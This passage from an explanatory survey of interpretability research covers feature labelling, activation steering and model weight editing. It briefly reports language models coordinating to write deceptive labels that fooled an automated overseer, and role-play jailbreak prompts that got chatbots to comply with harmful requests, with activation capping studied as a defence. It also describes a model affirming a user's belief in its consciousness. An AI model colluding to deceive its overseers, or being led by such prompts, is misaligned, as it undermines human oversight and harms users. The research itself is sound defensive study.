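Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60% for the model ResNet-50 and 54% for the model ViT-B/32, because people could still eliminate one of the two new images by looking at the examples that did *not* activate the unit. The 2023 study scored ResNet-50 slightly higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when each model is measured from its own baseline. We can therefore learn very little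 from the small differences between models in that study.

Colin and colleagues used a different task and tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Only two of the models, both ordinary image classifiers, allow a comparison by size. The larger scored 86 and the smaller 80, so the larger one was not harder to inspect. Four newer general-purpose models, the same size as the larger classifier, scored only 71 to 80. The best predictor of a high score was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the picture.

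The researchers also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy at classifying and segmenting images were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with so few models even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance. People also couldn't tell how well they were doing. They were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

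In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that GPT-4 had written a label for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Labeling neurons rather than some other unit may also have contributed to the poor results. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features were significantly easier to explain.

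Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether researchers could trace a behaviour through Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They studied how the model gets from the right answer to its letter in a multiple-choice test. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter about 25% of the time, no better than guessing, while the full model chose it 68% of the time. The researchers therefore could not study a smaller version instead.

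The researchers found the relevant parts by computing how much each attention head and MLP block contributed directly to the score of the correct letter. Of about 5,200 components, 45 supplied 80% of the positive total. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

Working out what the parts do was harder. Some heads seemed to pick out the "Nth item in a list", and much simplified versions of them worked as well as the originals on normal questions. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation was therefore partly right but too general. Because the small models could not do the task at all, the study can't show whether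 size made the heads hard to explain.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, silenced attention heads in different sizes of two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to a task. For continuing a repeated sequence, it took 22 heads in Pythia at 1.4 billion parameters and 28 at 6.9 billion, but only 6 in Qwen2.5 at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, a design used in Qwen2.5 in which several heads share part of their computation. Most leading models use this design or something like it, so they might be easier to analyse than their size suggests.

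There are reasons to be careful with this result:

- The two families also had different training data and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges.
- In the largest Qwen2.5 model, seven heads share each set of values, so disabling one set affects more of the model than disabling one head in Pythia does.
- For recalling facts, a single head in the first layer of the larger Qwen2.5 models was decisive. Damage that early could disrupt almost any task, in which case the head may have no special role in facts.
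- The trend with size depends on the test. In Pythia, the number of heads needed to disrupt recall fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew, when each model answered the facts it knew. On a shared set of easier facts, it went from 135 to 50 and back up to 93.

Developers can also build a model to be readable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models with an added module meant to represent human-understandable concepts. As training compute increased a thousandfold, all four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved, and the loss in capability was small and steady. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Chinchilla. The four measures also don't test whether people understand the model.

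### Letting models do the reading

When there is too much for people to read, they can have another model read it. In OpenAI's method, GPT-4 first received excerpts of text with a neuron's activation marked for each token, and wrote a short label for the neuron. It then received only the label and predicted how active the neuron would be in other excerpts. The label's score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations. For example, a good label for a neuron that responds to misspellings should let the model predict activity on "recieve" and none on "receive".

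Later methods ask easier questions. Kim and colleagues used three scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as chance:

- For the **detection score**, a model reads the label and decides which whole excerpts activate the feature.
- For the **fuzz score**, it decides whether the marked words in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature.
- The **embedding score** compares the embedding of the label with the embeddings of the excerpts, and does not need a model to make a judgment.

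Automatic labelling is cheap. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the same rate, labelling 34 million features would cost about $29,000, while labelling them by hand would take one person 280 years.

OpenAI found that more capable models wrote higher-scoring explanations of another model's internals, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. Larger models may also be better at describing their own activations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained small add-ons that let Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters do this. To check whether larger models did better only because they know more about most topics, the researchers also measured how well each model could describe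 a topic without naming it. That ability levelled off at a middle size, while the descriptions of activations kept improving. Without the add-ons, models of every size almost always failed to describe their activations.

Machines can do more of the inspection as models grow, even if people can't. The value of that inspection then depends on whether the labels the machines produce are correct.

### How labels go wrong

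A label can be too broad and still score well, because random text rarely includes the cases that would expose the mistake. Suppose a feature is active only for poodles, but its label is "dogs". The scoring model gets 20 excerpts about poodles and 20 random excerpts, one of which mentions a terrier. It will wrongly predict that the feature is active for the terrier and get everything else right, for a score of 39 out of 40.

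Labels can also be too narrow, especially when they come from the strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose highest activations were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with that bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued, in effect, that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair defence if the aim is to change the model, but it is less help to someone who uses the feature as an alarm, because most of the alarms would be false.

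An accurate description of when a neuron is active may still be wrong about what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's labels for both. The first test checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the text that fitted its label. The second changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model's output changed as the label implied. If a neuron supposedly represents years, for example, a researcher can give the model "The year after 2005 is", swap in the neuron's activation from a prompt about a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. Even the labels GPT-4 gave the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

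That audit covered neurons and labels written by a 2023 model, so its results may understate how well current methods work. Templeton and colleagues confirmed their interpretations of some features by intervening on them. For instance, turning up a feature for errors in code made Claude report an error in code that had none. But they chose those features by hand, and nobody has run this kind of check on millions of features.

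The process is also circular, since language models both write the labels and grade them. If the two models share a blind spot, the score won't reveal it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels that an automated overseer accepted.

### What people find when they check the labels

Kim and colleagues built a visual tool, DECODE, to help researchers familiar with sparse autoencoders diagnose these failures. They tested it on all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each feature had labels from three language models, and each label had the three scores described above.

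In the tool's first stage, an expert compares pairs of features that point in similar directions, to find cases where two features split one concept arbitrarily. In one pair, the first feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The label for the "state" feature was accurate, so the expert could see the problem only by comparing the two features.

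Next, the expert reads excerpts that activate a single feature and decides whether the labels describe them. If they don't, the expert decides why. The labels may have missed a pattern in the spelling or context, or the feature may be noisy, meaning it activates on text with nothing in common. This matters because a better prompt can fix a bad label, but a noisy feature requires retraining the autoencoder.

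No expert could label all 16,384 features in an afternoon, so DECODE trains a simple classifier on the expert's decisions and applies it to the rest. The expert first labels typical features chosen by DECODE, then those that are hardest to classify. Each of the three experts made between 138 and 168 judgments in about two hours.

The experts' results were similar, with 43% to 46% of the features in the noisy category and only 45% to 51% in the well-explained one. If that is right, the main problem is that almost half of the features in this dictionary have no clear meaning for a label to capture, however good the labelling model is.

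To check these results, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 made a reference set of 233 features. The researchers then used macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false ones in each of the five categories and averages the categories equally. A perfect score is 1. The automatic scores alone gave 0.36. The experts' complete results, including the classifier's extensions, were barely better, at 0.37, 0.40 and 0.41.

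The decisions that experts made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's copies of those decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts' results also correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features in the reference set. The automatic scores identified only 10% of them and passed 58% of them as well explained.

Combining the three experts raised the total to 0.62, but this doesn't show that three people can reliably check a whole dictionary. The reference set contained only features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so the combined group's score didn't test any of the classifier's decisions, and the other 16,151 features remained unchecked. The classifier may do better on those, since the tool was designed to give the experts the hardest cases. The reference set also reflects one researcher's reading of the categories, so it isn't an independent standard.

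The experts mostly ignored the automatic scores and relied more on points where the three labelling models agreed, which sometimes caused trouble. One expert read these points before the excerpts and later had to reverse three decisions. The two who looked at the excerpts first did not have this problem, so a tool like this should probably hide the labels until the user has formed an opinion.

### What is left for people

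If models can write labels and people can check only a small sample, models might also take over the investigation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, and had the agents invent training methods and data to reduce them. The best methods significantly reduced the problems and beat ideas from experienced researchers. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start with did not improve their results.

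These agents succeeded by changing how a model was trained and measuring its behaviour. Each of the ten problems already had public benchmarks, so an agent could try a change, see the score and try again. Their success suggests that reading activations may sometimes be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that an agent can read them.

Feature labels are a harder case because their scores are less trustworthy. An agent can improve a label's prediction score by trial and error, as Chen and colleagues' agents improved benchmark results, but the label can still be wrong. People can therefore contribute more by designing harder tests than by reading features in order. For the feature labelled "dogs", they can add excerpts about terriers. For a feature labelled "deception", they can decide which cases should count as deception, then check whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in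 those cases.

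## How can a person change a model's behaviour while it runs?

A person can use activation steering to change a model's behaviour while it runs. They can add a direction to an activation, turn one feature up or down, or keep an activation within a limit. The model goes back to normal as soon as the steering stops. Someone using a closed chatbot can steer the model this way only if the developer provides a control.

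### Adding a direction

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer, or several.
2. Choose a direction v for the property to change. A trait vector, a probe's weights or a feature from a sparse autoencoder can supply one.
3. As the model runs, replace the activation h at that layer with h′ = h + αv, usually at every token.
4. Read the output.
5. Adjust α. If nothing has changed, raise it, and if the text has become repetitive or confused, lower it.

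Suppose a toy model has the activation h = (3, 1), and its direction for politeness is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The reading along v is h·v = 2.6. The model replies politely if the reading is above 4 and bluntly otherwise. With α = 1, the new activation h + αv is (3.6, 1.8) and the reading is 3.6, so the reply is still blunt. With α = 2, the activation is (4.2, 2.6) and the reading is 4.6, so the reply is polite.

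The same change can unintentionally alter other properties. If formality lies along w = (1, 0), its reading has risen from 3 to 4.2. The two directions overlap by v·w = 0.6, so each added unit of politeness also adds 0.6 units of formality.

There is no standard scale for α. A good value depends on the length of v, the size of the model's activations and the number of layers involved, so people usually find it by trial and error. For the steering benchmark *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on half of the test instructions and measured the result on the other half.

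### Scaling one feature

A person can also change the strength of one sparse autoencoder feature and leave the others alone. The tool that Labarta and colleagues built for CLIP has a slider, m, that runs from −1 to 1 and changes a feature's strength from a to

a′ = a(1 + m).

In the nurse-or-doctor example, the "woman" feature has a strength of 3.3. Setting m = −1 removes the feature, m = −0.5 halves its strength to 1.65, m = 0 leaves it unchanged, and m = 1 doubles it to 6.6. The person then runs the picture through CLIP again to see whether the answer changes.

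Scaling is a special case of adding a direction. The activation moves by (a′ − a)v = mav, so the slider sets α to ma. If a feature has activation 3.3 and direction (0.6, 0.8), removing it subtracts 3.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.98, 2.64) from the model's activation. The size of the change therefore depends on how active the feature already is. This helps with corrections because removing "woman" has no effect on a picture where the feature is inactive. But scaling can't introduce a missing concept, because multiplying a feature's zero activation by any number leaves it at zero.

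Researchers introduce a concept by *clamping* its feature, which means setting the feature's strength to a fixed number whatever the input. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) first calculate the autoencoder's error in reconstructing an activation. They then change the chosen feature, rebuild the activation from the features, and add the error back. Without the last step, this error would alter the activation even if nobody had changed a feature.

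### Capping an activation

Adding a fixed vector pushes every activation, including those that were fine already. Capping changes only the activations that pass a limit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it to keep a chatbot in its normal role as a helpful assistant. To find the direction, the researchers took a model's average activation when it answered questions as itself and subtracted its average when it played other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost. At several layers, they then applied

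h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the direction, scaled to length one, and τ is the limit.

Let v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. If h = (3, 1), then h·v − τ = 1. The smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, so the activation stays the same. If h = (0.5, 1), then h·v − τ = −1.5, and the formula adds 1.5 in the direction of v to give (2, 1). Despite its name, this "cap" keeps h·v from falling below τ, and replacing min with max turns it into an upper limit.

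### Models built for correction

People use all these methods to look for controls in a model that wasn't designed to have them. A *concept bottleneck* model is built with controls. It first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. If one of these predictions is wrong, a person can correct it and the model recomputes the answer.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a bird 0.2 for "webbed feet" and 0.1 for "hooked beak", and scores "waterbird" as

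4 × webbed feet − 3 × hooked beak − 1.

The score is −0.5, so the model answers "land bird". A birdwatcher who can see webbed feet in the photograph changes the value for that concept from 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 2.7 and changes the answer to "waterbird". She needs no knowledge of neural networks, and she can be sure that the concept affects the answer because the formula includes it. With a sparse autoencoder, she would need to check both that a feature's label is accurate and that changing the feature has the expected effect.

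The drawback is that somebody has to choose the concepts. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original bottlenecks need a hand-written list and a dataset with every concept labelled. Newer versions use language models to propose the concepts, which brings in those models' biases, and the list still has to suit a particular task. If the classifier makes a mistake because of something that isn't on the list, the birdwatcher has no concept to correct.

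Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, applies a related idea to text. Nguyen (2026) explains in a company post, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, that the model's score for each possible token is a linear function of its concept activations. If a token's score includes the term 2c, where c is the activation of a concept, then raising c by 3 raises the score by exactly 6. The effect on a whole passage is harder to predict, because each token the model chooses influences the others.

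Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with blank positions and gradually fills them in. To add a concept, the software adds the concept's embedding at the positions that are still blank. To suppress one, it removes the concept's contribution before it reaches the output. One demonstration uses an open-ended prompt about things to know before starting. The model normally responds with a guide to installing games on a Mac, but when a concept is added, it writes about a different subject.

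Guide Labs tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, using another language model as the judge. The company reports that steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371, a loss of 16%. It combines the two steered scores into a harmonic mean of 0.997 and takes this as evidence that steering can add a concept without seriously harming the text. The scale goes above 1, as the quality scores show, so 0.997 is not a near-perfect score. The results cover adding concepts, not suppressing them, and include no comparison with prompting. Steerling-8B is also a base model, trained to continue text and not to follow instructions, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a chatbot.

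### The cost of steering harder

Most tests of steering use a language model as the judge, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They computed a *style vector* for each of six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments, using the same kind of subtraction that gives a trait vector. They added the vectors at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, at every layer of a version of Llama 3 while it responded to 19 prompts.

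The study had 190 participants, all native English speakers. Each read 48 responses to one prompt and rated them from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for how easy they were to understand. This produced more than 7,000 ratings.

Steering raised the average rating for five of the six emotions, but not for surprise. Between the lowest and highest steering strengths, disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86, fear from 0.85 to 4.80, and sadness and anger by about 2.2 points each. Joy started higher, at 2.57, peaked at 4.63 and fell to 3.83 at the highest strength.

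The text stayed about as easy to understand up to a strength of roughly 0.15, then became harder to understand, most sharply for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. The high ratings for disgust and fear therefore come from text that was already becoming less readable. Someone who wanted readable replies would have to accept a weaker emotion.

When the researchers steered towards anger, participants also noticed more disgust and sadness. An automatic emotion classifier mostly agreed with the human ratings, but for anger its disgust score rose much more than its anger score. Someone who relied on the classifier alone would have concluded that steering towards anger barely worked.

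Individual readers often disagreed, although averages over ten readers were fairly consistent for every emotion except surprise. A setting that works on average may therefore seem too strong or too weak to a particular person. The researchers chose this version of Llama 3 because it had responded well to style vectors in early trials, so other models may be harder to steer. They did not test the obvious alternative of asking the model to sound disgusted.

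### Steering as a test of an explanation

Even when steering is a poor way to control a model, it can test an explanation, as the swap of Texas for California did. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) that all interpretability methods should have to pass such a test. Turning up a feature should bring its concept into the text, and the rest of the text should still make sense.

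The experiment used ten simple topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and four language models. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so that almost any topic could fit. An attempt succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with those of human readers at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model being tested.

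The most successful methods were the *logit lens* and a variant of it. The logit lens interprets an activation by applying the model's final step to it, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Running that step approximately in reverse gives a change to the activation that raises a chosen word's score. With these methods, the topic appeared in about 50% to 60% of outputs while coherence stayed close to normal. However, the test favoured them because they promote a particular word and success meant producing that word. They are little use for a concept that no single word captures.

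Probes did worse, although every probe had perfect accuracy on its training and test sentences. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned something that only correlated with the topic in those sentences. Sparse autoencoder features also needed large changes to have much effect. One reason was that some labels were inaccurate. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" was partly about beans. The researchers also rebuilt the activation without adding back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so even the smallest edit disturbed the model.

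Too much steering made the text incoherent with every method. At a moderate strength, the logit lens produced a plausible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica. At the highest strength, it produced text about a favourite song called "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" by a band whose name was the same word repeated. When the researchers steered towards religion, one output included the words "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim". A keyword detector would count that output as a success, so a steering test also needs to measure coherence.

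Many features may not work as controls. Joseph and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time in CLIP until strengthening it further changed nothing, and measured how the probabilities shifted across a vocabulary of about 5,000 concepts. Their *steerability* score is roughly the sum of the squared changes in probability. A feature that moves all the probability to one concept scores close to 1, while one that spreads it evenly over n concepts scores about 1/n. They set the threshold for steerability at 0.10, the score for an even spread over ten concepts.

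In CLIP's deeper layers, about 10% to 15% of features passed. In one layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 tested features passed, including about 100 that moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". Individual neurons passed at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could steer the model toward about 550 concepts and the neurons toward about 50.

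A feature that passes the threshold isn't necessarily useful, since it could promote two unrelated concepts, such as "carrot" and "organization". Some features that fail may still work in combination with others, or represent something for which the vocabulary has no word. The test also measures only the effect of turning a feature up. Joseph and colleagues got their practical results by turning features down, for example to stop written words from misleading CLIP, and this worked best in the middle layers. So the 10% to 15% figure is a reasonable guide for adding concepts but not for removing them.

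### Steering compared with prompting

The simplest alternative to steering a chatbot is to ask it for the desired behaviour. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in AxBench, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two versions of Gemma 2. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

A judge model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's request, and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which weights low scores more heavily than an ordinary average does. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept endlessly.

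Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier point that a readable property need not affect the output. The direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks steered much better, but still fell well short of prompting. Fine-tuning came second to prompting, scoring 0.615 with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, and 0.741 with the best variant.

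For every steering method, a higher strength made the model worse at following the user's request. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to about 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while the scores for autoencoder features hardly changed. This is probably because developers train chatbots to follow instructions but not to cope with altered activations.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a tool called Auto Steer that takes a request such as "be funny" and chooses which of the model's internal features to adjust, and by how much. In a small test in early 2025, with ten such requests and two Llama models, adding the request to the prompt worked at least as well as Auto Steer for most requests. Auto Steer also lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Using both together changed behaviour the most, but coherence still fell.

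### Choosing better features

Sparse autoencoders scored low in AxBench, which drew several replies. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been choosing features based on what the features detect rather than how they affect the output.

For example, one feature in Gemma 2 is strongly active on the word "primary", but turning it up either had no effect or made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature promotes the word "hair", and turning it up by the right amount produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that are active on particular words were common in the first half of the model, while features that promote particular words were common in the last third, and few features did both.

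Arad and colleagues find the second kind by turning a feature up while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and checking whether the words the feature should promote become more likely. This takes one run of the model per feature. When they kept only the features that passed the strictest version of this check, the AxBench scores for the two layers of the larger model were 0.546 and 0.470.

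The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The paper's own rerun without feature selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection itself multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Prompting scored more than 1.07 on both layers, about twice as much as the selected features. The comparison with prompting also favours the selected features, because each concept in the benchmark has its own feature. Dropping a feature therefore removes its concept from the average, while the prompting score covers all the concepts.

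*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features for steering by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. This method beat Arad and colleagues' check on all three models in the study. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach. Feature splitting may spread one concept across several features, and features closely related to the top-scoring ones often steer about as well.

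Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. These were only the best matches, not a random sample of concepts.

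In their results, the features scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the request. A well-chosen feature can get baseball into a reply, but it makes the reply worse. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also found that the judge model gave a zero to some replies that clearly matched the intended topic, so the benchmark may somewhat underrate steering.

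The best recent results come from varying the strength of steering from token to token. Ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token, whereas a prompt affects some tokens more than others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a small model to imitate this effect by setting the strength for each token. The method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting is still better for complex instructions, which a single direction cannot represent.

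*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested goals at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting for the broadest goals but fell further behind as the goals became more specific. Prompting worked about equally well at every level, so it is the better first choice for most everyday purposes.

### When the prompt is the problem

Prompting helps less when the person writing the prompt is trying to make the model misbehave. *The Assistant Axis* tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model.

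The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the readings they had collected, about where the model's ordinary replies lie. They applied it to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies fell by almost 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a large improvement, but a model that went along with 80% of the prompts before would still go along with about a third of them.

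Capping also helped in long conversations where nobody was attacking the model. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and said relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen's replies were more measured and did not encourage the belief.

Capping may work somewhat less well in practice. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits, then reported the best one's results on the same tests they had used to choose it. They also compared capping with an unprotected model, so it is unclear how much capping adds to a good defensive instruction.

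The limit may also need adjusting for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set on English text do not carry over to other languages. If a model's normal replies in another language fall below the English limit, capping will alter them.

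## How can a correction be made to last, and how is it checked?

To make a correction last after steering stops, developers have to change the model's weights, either directly or by further training. If steering adds the same vector αv to a layer's output at every token, the simplest way is to add αv to that layer's bias, the constant part of its output, before releasing the model. This also makes the side effects of steering permanent.

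A lasting correction can also start from a person's judgement about what the model got wrong. The person may know the right fact, see that the model relied on the wrong evidence, or have better examples to train on. Someone with access to the weights then has to turn that judgement into a change that fixes the whole fault and changes little else in the model.

### Rewriting one fact

The best-known weight edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in downtown", and Seattle. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls the object, they ran the same sentence three times:

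1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation while the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

If restoring that single activation makes the model answer "Seattle" again, the answer depends on information in that activation. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed much more than the attention heads.

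Meng and colleagues concluded that an MLP in the middle layers works like a lookup table. A *key* k, which represents the subject, goes in, and a *value* Wk, which holds information about the subject, comes out. W is the second of the MLP's two weight matrices. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first average the key over about 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle", which gives k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, they change W so that k\* produces v\*:

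W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and turns the change away from directions that many other keys share. The change is rank-one, meaning that it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. This leaves a recognisable trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

Suppose, as a toy example, that W returns every key unchanged and C has no effect. If k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 2), then Λ = (−1, 2). The edit adds Λ to any key's output in proportion to that key's overlap with k\*. A landmark with the key (0, 1) has no overlap, so its value stays the same. Another with the key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its value moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2). This is the value for Paris, so the model now places that landmark in Paris too.

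Meng and colleagues tested for this kind of spillover with false facts, which the model could not already have learned. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each to a fresh copy. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96% with a paraphrase. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it still preferred that answer in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer instead, that figure was 40%.

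These results show which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, but not whether the text it writes makes sense. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, and correcting that takes a second edit. Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store facts, not for maintaining the models.

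A successful edit is weaker evidence of where a model stores a fact than it first seemed. The edits worked best in the middle layers, as the tracing predicted, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that knowing where tracing locates a particular fact helps little in choosing which layer to edit.

### Whether the model uses the new fact

An edit to one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also change the currency its ticket office takes to euros. Editing methods often fail to make these further changes. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls them "ripple effects", but also uses that term for an edit's harmful side effects.

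Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested edited models on questions that take two to four steps to answer, such as naming the head of state of a footballer's country. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL recalled 61.5% of the new facts directly but answered only 12.5% of the multi-step questions correctly. They found that multi-step questions use parts of the middle and late layers that direct recall doesn't, so an edit to the stored fact can leave those parts unchanged.

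The paper's own method traces the components that matter for a multi-step question, then trains a small LoRA add-on only in those components. This raised multi-step accuracy on GPT-2 XL to 49%, compared with 26% for LoRA without the tracing. Another method, CaKE, does no tracing for each fact and fine-tunes the model on generated multi-step examples. It scored 41% on GPT-2 XL and 56% on the larger GPT-J, where the traced method scored 59%. Better training examples alone may therefore give most of the improvement over ROME. Tracing also needs a multi-step question to start from, so somebody has to anticipate how people will use the fact.

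*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) likewise found that ROME and fine-tuning handle the consequences of an edit poorly. KN, an older method that edits individual neurons, looked more promising in that paper, but in Meng and colleagues' tests it usually failed to make the edit.

An edited model may not have learned the statement used to edit it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used nine recent methods to change 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After the edit, they gave the model the unfinished sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". It should not have answered "English", but it often did.

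MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once. On one dataset, a model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98% of ordinary prompts, but also to 69% of negated ones. When the researchers instead edited the model with negated sentences, such as "is not English", it still answered "English" to 82% of the ordinary prompts. They suspect that the edit only links the name to the new word, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

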